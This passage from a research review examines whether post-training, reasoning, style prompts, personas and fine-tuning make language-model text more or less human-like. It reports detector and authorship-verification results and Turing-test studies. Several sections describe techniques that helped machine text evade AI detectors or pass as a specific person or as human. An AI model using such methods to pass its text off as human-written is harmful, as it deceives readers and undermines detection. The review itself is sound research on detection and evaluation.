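When asked about soil for a cactus, the base model wrote, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The fine-tuned model recommended a well-drained, sandy loam with a pH between 6.5 and 7.5 and plenty of organic matter, such as compost. The RLHF model repeated nearly all of this and added unrequested advice about watering and sunlight. Its answer was the longest and would probably be judged the most helpful, but a gardener replying to a friend might well write something as short as the base model's answer.

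GPTZero needs at least 150 characters, so it can't score an answer as short as the base model's. Longer answers probably explain part of the rise on general instructions. But Fast-DetectGPT's results varied less with length than GPTZero's, so length is unlikely to explain all of Fast-DetectGPT's increase.

Each comparison used only 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. At that size, an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. The rise on general instructions is too large to be chance. The fall on Stack Exchange questions is borderline, and the step from 0.91 to 0.89 could easily be noise.

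The Stack Exchange result is the better comparison in one respect, because its human answers came from the same site rather than from an unrelated field. But many Stack Exchange answers mix prose with code, which Xu and Zubiaga think GPTZero handles badly.

The training data for the two tasks also differed. For general instructions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the example answers for fine-tuning, and language models imitating human raters supplied the preferences, so this was technically AI feedback. A language model also judged the results. The Stack Exchange model was trained on answers that people had written and voted on, and its text was harder for both detectors to recognize after RLHF than after fine-tuning alone. One pair of tasks can't prove that the data source caused the difference, but it is a reason not to attribute the rise on general instructions to the training algorithm.

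### Continuations of the same opening

Anand, Singh and colleagues made a better-matched comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). They took 100 human-written openings from each of five kinds of text: scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Nearly all of the originals predated ChatGPT. Base models and their post-trained versions, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then continued each opening. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the original author's, and filtered out base-model text that had broken down.

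Pangram flagged 98.5% of continuations from post-trained models as machine-written, but 9.2% of those from base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag post-trained text more often than base-model text.

Anand and colleagues discount Fast-DetectGPT because it also flagged more of the human text. In their accuracy test, Pangram was the best at separating human text from post-trained text, with 98.2% accuracy compared with 87.5% for Fast-DetectGPT. However, the test included no base-model text, so it can't show which detector recognizes that text best.

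The two kinds of model also received different prompts. A base model got the raw opening, sometimes with a line saying, for example, that a short story follows. A post-trained model was told to begin with the given words and write, for example, a news article about a summarized event. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave three pairs of models the same raw text. The post-trained model's detection rate was still higher by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompts therefore explain some of the gap, and perhaps most of it for Qwen.

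**Overlap with human text.** Anand and colleagues also used a measure that involves no detector. They built an index of about 3.5 terabytes of text, almost all of it from before 2023, including web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts, news and books. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in the index, then averaged the lengths:

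$$\text{overlap density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

Here N is the number of words and ℓ_i is the length of the run that starts at word i. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on Venus" and its longest matches in the index are "the cat sat on" and "on Venus", the runs starting at the five words have lengths 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the overlap density is 2.4.

The second group of columns gives the share of words that fall within matching runs of at least ten words.

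| Kind of text | Density: human | Base | Post-trained | Long runs: human (%) | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 64.7 | 37.5 | 23.7 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 67.6 | 26.4 | 11.8 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 18.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 51.7 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 12.0 |

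Post-trained text overlapped least with the index in every row. The human figures are too high to serve as a target, because the index probably contains many of the human texts, and a newly written human text would match less. For example, the index includes the same collection of papers that supplied the abstracts, and essays from the same website.

The comparison between base and post-trained models is more informative, but a base model that recites a passage from its training data scores very well on overlap, even though reciting is not writing like a person. The gap between the two kinds of model was also smallest for opinion pieces, where the index covered the source least well.

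Closeness to human text was not a sign of good writing either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the post-trained models' continuations had a win rate over the base models' of 94.4% for fluency and 97.4% for relevance.

### Grammar

Linguistic features can show how texts differ from human writing, which a detector's score cannot. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs write like humans?* that models overuse phrases such as "leaning on his agility". They started with 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave each of six models about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the next 500 words of the original. They dropped texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

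They then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to study how English varies between situations. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, "that" clauses as subjects at 2.6 times, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. It used passives that don't name who acted at roughly half the human rate.

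The instruct versions of Llama 3 showed similar patterns, while the two base versions were much closer to the human rates in both vocabulary and grammar. Larger models were no closer than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues describe the style as dense and full of nouns, and they found it even when the original was informal speech. Whether the style fits the context matters as much as how often its features appear, since nominalizations are normal in an academic article but a person telling a story on a podcast would use far fewer.

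The base models' grammar was more human-like on average, but some of their texts were ones no person would write. Llama 3 8B Base, for example, used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times.

### Conversation

The results for dialogue are less one-sided. People tend to adjust their language to the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do this as much as people do. They used the base and instruct versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models and three sets of dialogues: everyday conversations written by learners of English, film scripts, and radio interviews. From the sixth turn onwards, a model replaced one of the two speakers. The researchers compared each of the model's turns, and each of the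 original speaker's, with the other speaker's previous turn.

The table gives averages for the eight models of each type. "New words" is the percentage of words in a turn that were not in the previous turn, so a lower figure means more echoing. "Shared names" is the percentage overlap in proper nouns between the two turns.

| Dialogues | New words: human | Base | Instruct | Shared names: human | Base | Instruct |
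|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | 75.7 | 67.3 | 73.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Film scripts | 75.6 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Radio interviews | 58.6 | 49.6 | 63.0 | 25.8 | 12.1 | 20.3 |

Base models echoed the other speaker more than people did. Instruct models were closer to people on average in all three sets (everyday conversations, film scripts and interviews), although Gemma's instruct versions echoed too little in the interviews. Instruct models repeated names much more than people did in the conversations and scripts. In the interviews, where people often repeat names, instruct models were closer to people than base models were.

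Blevins and colleagues also measured how well turn lengths matched, but their published scores for film scripts and radio interviews are identical for all 16 models. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the table omits them.

A model can match the wording of the previous turn without adapting to it. The largest base Llama used too few quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns in the everyday conversations contained none, so the model matched them by default. The researchers suspect that base models imitate their context because they learned to continue whole documents in a consistent style, whereas people accommodate one another for social reasons.

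The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.4, which makes the choice of tokens less random. This may also have put base models at a disadvantage, because low temperatures can make them repetitive. Anand and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The dialogues were scripted or constrained, so a model that resembles them may still not resemble people chatting. Even so, these results are evidence against a general rule that post-training makes every aspect of a model's language less human.

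### Predicting what people do

Models can also be compared with people by how well they predict people's choices and mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. A model is given the instructions and the transcript so far, then assigns a probability to each possible response. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's response, so a lower score means a better prediction.

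In one experiment, people judged whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant wrongly rejected "seaplane". A model that gave this mistake a 10% chance would score 2.3 on it, and a model that gave it 1% would score 4.6 (lower is better). To score well, a model has to predict people's errors as well as their correct answers.

The researchers tested models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were small. The average Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, was 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with training on images. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.11 means a randomly chosen score from the instruct model is worse than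 one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The gap for instruct models grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. This trend comes from one developer, so it may not hold for others.

Excess certainty alone doesn't explain the post-trained models' worse scores, a possibility Binz and colleagues considered. A model that put nearly all its probability on the most common response would score badly whenever someone chose another, but its first choice would still match people's responses as often as the base model's. In the experiments with fixed options, post-trained models' first choices matched less often. An unfamiliar format doesn't explain the scores either, since putting the transcripts into the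 models' usual chat format made the instruct models' predictions worse.

The gap was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. This seems to conflict with Contreras Kallens and colleagues' finding that the RLHF version of GPT-3 was closest to people on language tasks. The models' age may partly explain the difference. The original GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so further training could have brought it closer to people just by getting it to do the task. Current base models may need less of that help, particularly when given a transcript of many earlier responses.

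These experiments mostly record choices, ratings and button presses, so they provide only indirect evidence about prose. The loss is avoidable, since a model called Centaur predicted people better after fine-tuning on human responses.

### Whether detectors mainly recognize assistants

Pangram and GPTZero may classify base-model text as human because their training data includes little of it. People mostly want to catch text from chatbots, so developers have good reason to train detectors on chatbot text. A detector trained that way could learn to recognize the assistant style and label everything else as human.

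Results from Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, fit this explanation. They had Llama 3 8B and its instruct version continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's continuations a 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. The instruct version's continuations averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen 3 8B, and also when the first sentence was machine-written. They conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning and to the surrounding context than to any fixed property of machine text.

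Pangram's rate of 9.2% for base models in Anand and colleagues' study is therefore poor evidence that base models' text is nearly human. Reinhart and colleagues ran a fairer test by training classifiers on text from the same models they wanted to recognize, including base models. One classifier used the 66 grammatical features to decide whether the human author or one of the six models had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven sources, and most of its mistakes confused two models from the same developer. It attributed only 4.2% of the machine texts to people, even though a third of those texts came from base models.

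A trained classifier can therefore recognize base-model text, though less easily than instruct text. A simpler classifier, trained to separate human text from one model's text at a time, was about 75% accurate for the base Llamas and well above 90% for the other models. Classifiers trained on instruct models also did better than chance on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, which they had never seen, while those trained on base models did not. This suggests that instruct models from different developers share some stylistic features.

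The objection affects the size of the gap that Pangram and GPTZero show, but not most of the other evidence. The counts of grammatical features, the overlap with human text and the predictions of human responses do not use a trained detector. The objection also does not cast doubt on Pangram's high rate for post-trained text, since Pangram can separate that text from human writing regardless of how it performs on base models.

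Probability-based detectors don't learn from labelled chatbot text, so the objection doesn't explain why Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose on Xu and Zubiaga's instruction task. Results vary among these detectors, however. In Anand and colleagues' study, Binoculars, also probability-based, flagged post-trained text more often than base-model text, but Fast-DetectGPT did not.

### How much of the change comes from RLHF

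As with vocabulary, comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't link the change to any one part of post-training. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, but add that developers haven't published enough about their methods to identify a more precise cause. Binz and colleagues' results, and the more human-like conversational turns that Blevins and colleagues found, also reflect only post-training as a whole.

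There is some evidence that a large part of the change comes earlier, from supervised fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues tested an intervention on Tülu 3's internal activity after each stage of training. In the version with fine-tuning alone, the intervention reduced Pangram's detection rate by 51 percentage points for college essays, 56 for fiction and 59 for scientific abstracts. Drops this large are possible only if Pangram was already flagging more than half of the text in each category before preference training.

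This doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Tülu 3 learned mostly from other models' answers, and models such as GPT-4o had already been through preference training. The habits that appear during Tülu 3's fine-tuning could therefore come partly from another model's RLHF.

Xu and Zubiaga measured RLHF separately from fine-tuning and found that, on general instructions, it raised detectability about as much as fine-tuning had. This increase can be attributed to RLHF because the two versions of the model differ only in the last stage of training. But it did not appear on Stack Exchange questions, and it comes from one small model that learned from simulated preferences and wrote longer answers as a result. A more decisive test would start several models from the same base and vary one part of post-training at a time, as Anand and colleagues recommend.

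## Whether step-by-step prompts, reasoning models or personas make text pass as human

Users can't undo an assistant's post-training, but they can ask it to plan before writing, choose a reasoning model, or describe the style or persona they want. Of these, describing a style or persona has the clearest effect on whether the text passes as human.

### Planning before writing

There is little direct evidence on whether chain-of-thought prompting makes text more human-like, because research on such prompts has mostly measured accuracy. In the closest experiments, researchers ask a model to imitate a particular author, with and without a planning stage.

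Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o imitate people's emails, text messages and tweets. For each kind of text, the model rewrote a passage by somebody else in the style of each target author, using samples of that author's writing. The researchers compared four kinds of prompt:

- a one-sentence request
- a request for the model to write detailed instructions for itself, which it then followed
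- a role as a specialist in mimicry, with a checklist of features such as punctuation and rare words
- a planning procedure called tree of thoughts, in which the model wrote three plans, voted for one, wrote five drafts from it and voted again

Six authorship verification methods then estimated whether the target author had written the result. Each method gives a text a score, which the researchers converted into a log-likelihood ratio:

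$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different authors})}$$

A positive ratio means the imitation fooled the method. Most ratios were negative under all four prompts, and planning did not consistently do better than the one-sentence request.

Some methods even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. For emails, the rejection rate of LUAR, a neural network, was 69% higher for the imitations, which means it rejected at most 59% of other people's emails. Zeng and Nini's explanation is that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. They measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. In all three kinds of text, GPT-4o's imitations had higher ratios than the writing of the people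 it imitated. This doesn't contradict Gude and colleagues' result for word variety, which concerned a whole collection of articles rather than repetition within one text.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about chain-of-thought prompting because it used tree of thoughts, which combines planning with a choice among drafts. It also tested whether software would accept the text as a particular person's work. Readers might still believe a human wrote the text even if it imitated that person poorly.

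Other researchers have reported gains from planning, and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Chen and Moscholios found that tree-of-thoughts prompting improved imitation, and Jemama and Kumar found that the prompting strategy made a substantial difference. Alperin and colleagues used more elaborate attacks with open models and fooled verification systems in up to 78% of attempts.

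These findings conflict less than they seem. Zeng and Nini based their planning procedure on Chen and Moscholios's, but they point out that most earlier studies measured similarity or asked people to judge the text, and did not test it against forensic methods. A prompt can bring a text closer to an author's style without bringing it close enough to pass. The choice of author may matter too, since researchers have often used famous people, whose writing the model may have seen in training. The 78% is a maximum, so it measures what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what planning usually adds.

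### Prose from reasoning models

Reasoning models plan without being told to, so their prose might benefit even where a planning prompt does little. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests this with short stories. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories, each pair based on the same premise, without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities. A panel of language models also scored every story.

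| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (%) | 95% interval | Votes for its authenticity (%) | Pairs where the judge favoured it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 27.4–57.5 | 47.9 | 95 |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0 | 43.4–77.5 | 55.7 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning against GPT-4o | 62.9 | 45.7–80.8 | 52.1 | 100 |

Every interval for the overall vote includes 50%, so readers had no clear preference in any of the comparisons. Votes on authenticity, the quality closest to human-likeness, were also split almost evenly. The study was small enough that it could have missed a difference of less than about 13 percentage points.

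Readers also disagreed with one another. Any two of them chose the same story overall 51.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to differences in taste, and argue that readers could recognize a clear difference because all seven agreed on three pairs of stories. But chance alone would produce about one unanimous pair in 60, so three such pairs are weak evidence.

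Comparing DeepSeek's R1 and V3 is a better test of reasoning training than comparing GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. R1 and V3 share a base model, but the test is still imperfect because R1's post-training used different data and also changed its style.

The automatic judge favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. The judge's scores had correlated fairly well (0.64) with human ratings of older stories, but those stories varied more in quality. The 98.3% also overstates how strongly the judge preferred the reasoning model. It favoured R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, but scored R1's stories only 0.21 points higher on average on a five-point scale.

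The judge may partly have preferred short sentences. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher scores. Readers also tended to choose the story with shorter sentences, so their slight preference for GPT-5 may also reflect a change of style. However, R1 and V3 hardly differ in sentence length, so the judge must have been responding to something else in their stories.

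*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on writing and mathematics, and found that reasoning added little to writing scores. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, from 71.2 to 71.8, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, from 20.9% to 67.3%. Across three pairs of models and two writing tests, reasoning improved scores by 0.3% to 1.2% in relative terms.

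One possible reason is that the models rarely checked their work or tried another approach when writing. Liu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the reasoning traces, and it found that the models often did one or the other on mathematical problems but mostly set out what to do on writing tasks. This fits how developers train these models, because checking helps when a problem has a correct answer, and a story doesn't have one. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to criticize and revise its drafts. It scored 83.8 on WritingBench, compared with 80.2 for a version with more ordinary training. Language models assigned these scores, which measure quality, so the revised text may be no more human-like.

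In *SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), all four trained detectors were better at identifying sentences from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, than sentences from a chat model, Kimi K2. The machine-written sentences replaced about 30% of those in biomedical texts and news articles. DeepSeek's were 46–52% shorter than the human prose around them, and Kimi's were 32–34% shorter. But this is only a correlation in two models, which also differ in training data, post-training and default settings, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the difference to reasoning.

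### How well experienced readers detect machine text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 magazine and newspaper articles and had models write another 150 with the same titles, subtitles and approximate lengths. Five freelancers who often used language models for writing and editing judged whether a person or a model had written each one, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model.

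The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles that readers and detectors caught in three of the five batches. In the last column, o1-pro also had instructions for making its text seem human.

| Reader or detector | GPT-4o | o1-pro | o1-pro with humanizing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Least accurate expert | 86.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
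| GPTZero | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 86.7 | 23.3 |

Some detectors recognized fewer of o1-pro's articles than GPT-4o's, the opposite of what happened with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Each detection rate comes from only 30 articles, and the two models wrote about different topics, so the drop can't be attributed to reasoning either. Four of the experts still identified at least 90% of o1-pro's articles, although they were slightly less confident. The fifth expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro could write informally.

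The experts looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does.

Experience with language models made a great difference. Four people who seldom or never used them for writing caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. They were nearly as confident as the experts, and some took any unusual word as a sign of AI. The results show that some readers can detect machine text very reliably, but not how common such readers are, because the researchers found the first expert by chance among their early participants and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds.

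GPT-4o did not become a better detector of machine text when Russell and colleagues told it to reason step by step. It identified 42.0% of the machine-written articles, down from 71.3% with a plain request, though it also mislabelled fewer human articles (2.0%, down from 6.7%).

### Asking for a human style

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* tested whether prompts could help models avoid the habits that give machine text away. Its 19 readers were researchers with experience of language models, and they judged text in their native languages. With the original prompts, they identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time on average across 16 datasets in nine languages. They then wrote new prompts that asked for concrete details, a less formulaic structure, and more variety in length and sentiment. Accuracy fell on all 13 datasets that were retested, to an average of 72.5%. Because the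 readers had written the new prompts, they knew what the models had been told to change, and readers without that knowledge might have done worse.

The averages combine very different results. With the original prompts, accuracy was close to 100% for answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site but only about 50% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and tweets in Arabic dialects. A style prompt can do little to make text pass as human when readers already can't tell it from human writing.

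Some habits also persisted under the new instructions. Chinese student essays were still organised with "firstly", "then", "moreover" and "finally". Arabic tweets became more personal, but many ended with irrelevant hashtags. Cultural detail and variety across a whole set of texts remained difficult. A model can follow an instruction to avoid bullet points in each answer, but when it writes each text separately, it has no access to the earlier ones and can't check whether it is repeating their structure.

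In Russell and colleagues' experiment, humanizing instructions helped o1-pro evade GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, but the majority of the experts still identified every o1-pro article as machine-written. The instructions made the task harder for some experts. One mistook 23.3% of the human articles in that batch for machine text, up from 6.7% in the batch with ordinary o1-pro articles.

Making text more human-like also doesn't necessarily make people like it more. In the multilingual study, readers generally preferred human text when they could recognize it. On the datasets where they found it harder to recognize, they preferred machine text at least two-thirds of the time.

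### Imitating an ordinary author

Giving a model examples of someone's writing is another way to specify a style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, did this for 400 ordinary writers. A model received a summary of something the author had written and had to write the full text, either with no samples of the author's work or with five. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

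| Kind of text | Accepted as the author's: no samples (%) | Five samples (%) | Labelled human by GPTZero: no samples (%) | Five samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.9 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 20.5 |
| Emails | 86.0 | 96.4 | 1.9 | 54.3 |
| Online forums | 53.3 | 65.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Blogs | 10.4 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 18.7 |

The samples helped with every kind of text, but blogs and forums remained difficult. The high acceptance rates for news and emails are weak evidence of stylistic imitation. The verification model compared each imitation with the text that the summary described, so the two shared their content, and most imitations passed even when the imitating model had seen no samples. Zeng and Nini's test was stricter because the imitations used content from a different author.

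GPTZero labelled 54.3% of Gemini's emails as human, the highest share for any model. For GPT-4o, the share was 16.9% for emails and below 1% for everything else. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at recognizing text from GPT models, so the gap may not mean that Gemini wrote more naturally.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results very little. Giving the model the opening words of the original text helped more, raising the share of forum posts that GPTZero labelled human from 10.9% to 22.1% across three models. Choosing samples of about the same length as the target raised that share to 51.5%, but lowered the share for news articles and emails.

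Gupta and Ishihara tested how well newer models could imitate product reviews by 100 Amazon customers with consistent styles. They used a simple prompt with little guidance and a complex one with a description of the style features to imitate and an instruction not to copy. They counted an imitation as successful if, on a measure of writing style, it was as close to the customer's reviews as reviews by the same person usually are to one another.

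| Model | Success, simple prompt (%) | Success, complex prompt (%) | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, complex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 | 36 | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

The detailed style description made little difference, except that it worsened Grok's imitations. Grok and DeepSeek hardly ever succeeded, although both ran in their reasoning versions.

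Gemini's success came largely from copying the customers' own sentences, which a style measure can't distinguish from skilled imitation. Its reviews contained between three and four sentences each that matched the customer's exactly, even when the prompt forbade copying. Other sentences had only small changes. For example, one customer wrote that the hard part was convincing Fitbit to implement something, and Gemini replaced "Fitbit" with "the developers". When the researchers compared customers' own reviews with one another, they found only 58 exact matches in total.

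### Personas in conversation

A persona prompt tells a model what kind of person to be as well as how to write. Its best-known successes come from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran this test with several language models. According to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had a carefully written personality. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 also passed versions of the test. The models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people than when they behaved like polished assistants. In a UC San Diego news release, *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test*, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

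A perfect imitation would win half the games, because judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model with a persona can deceive people, but weaker evidence that it writes as people do.

In earlier tests, models passed as human less often. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that GPT-4, using Jones and Bergen's best prompt, had passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human participants. That test used an older model and a different format, so the rise to 73% can't be attributed to the persona alone. In a much larger experiment by Jannai and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model with a persona. Players talking to a model recognized it 60% of the time.

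Later research has widened the range of tasks. *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Its language tasks were conversation, word association and describing images.

Models do well in conversation even though Russell and colleagues' experts caught nearly every article. Chat messages are short and informal, which leaves fewer chances to notice a formulaic structure or a vague conclusion. Participants in a Turing test also need not have any experience of editing machine text, and Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were close to guessing even with whole articles. The success of personas may therefore depend as much on the setting and the judge as on the prompt.

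Imitating a particular person in conversation is harder than seeming human, because the judge may know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted for up to ten minutes with two partners and tried to pick out the author. When the partners were the system and the real author, judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the partners were the system and a friend who was also imitating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10.

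Neither result differs significantly from chance. With only 20 rounds, judges' true rate of recognizing the author could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also helped the system, because each conversation had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and judges could not ask about shared memories. In the Individual Turing Test, a related test that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, current methods failed to convince a volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

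## Training and interventions that target human-likeness

Asking a model for a human style does little to fool experienced readers, and ordinary post-training mostly moves text away from human writing. Both results may reflect what developers were aiming for more than what their methods can do. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO could in principle make text more human-like if they used different examples or preferences.

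### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content.

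The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Each model then learned to write the passages from their descriptions. The researchers kept the passages that the writers and models later had to recreate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which excerpt came from a model. The writers never judged their own excerpts. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

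| Readers and question | Prompted models (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Writers: better written | 27 | 58 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers: better written | 57 | 70 |

The first column converts the published odds ratios into percentages. The ratios look more dramatic because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. For example, a share of 74% gives a ratio of about 8. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to describe the same experiment. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it. These higher figures would fit a count of majority verdicts, since three writers judged each pair.

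Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so a model can lose much of its recognizable assistant style after that stage. Supervised fine-tuning removed that style here, although it seems to have given Tülu 3 much of its detectable style. These copies of GPT-4o were trained on text by literary authors rather than text from other models.

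The two conditions aren't perfectly matched, because the prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and three models. The low detection rates may show only that fine-tuning removed the assistant style, not that it removed other machine habits. The readers' judgments can't settle this, because nobody asked them which excerpt a person had written. Their preference for the fine-tuned text may also depend on the task, because these writers don't normally imitate another author's voice, and the model had trained on the author's complete works.

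Before fine-tuning, the writers were less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers' choices were much less related to the scores. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly explained their choices by flow, organisation and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. A reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would therefore have done little to discourage the machine style.

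### Preference training with human-sounding answers

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) had Llama 3 70B answer each question twice, once in a natural, conversational way and once formally and impersonally. They then used DPO on 10,884 of these pairs to train three small instruct models to favour the conversational answer.

Volunteers compared answers from the new models and the original instruct models and chose the one that seemed more human-like. They picked the new model's answer 89.6% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 89.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 79.6% for Mistral Nemo. Preference training can therefore make answers sound more human when the training preferences favor human-like answers.

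The votes don't measure how close the answers came to human writing, because models wrote both answers in every pair. The original models often said they were only language models, which made the choice easy for voters. The same process produced the test and training questions, and most of the 2,000 votes came from high-school students who were not native English speakers. The training data contained a model's imitation of human conversation.

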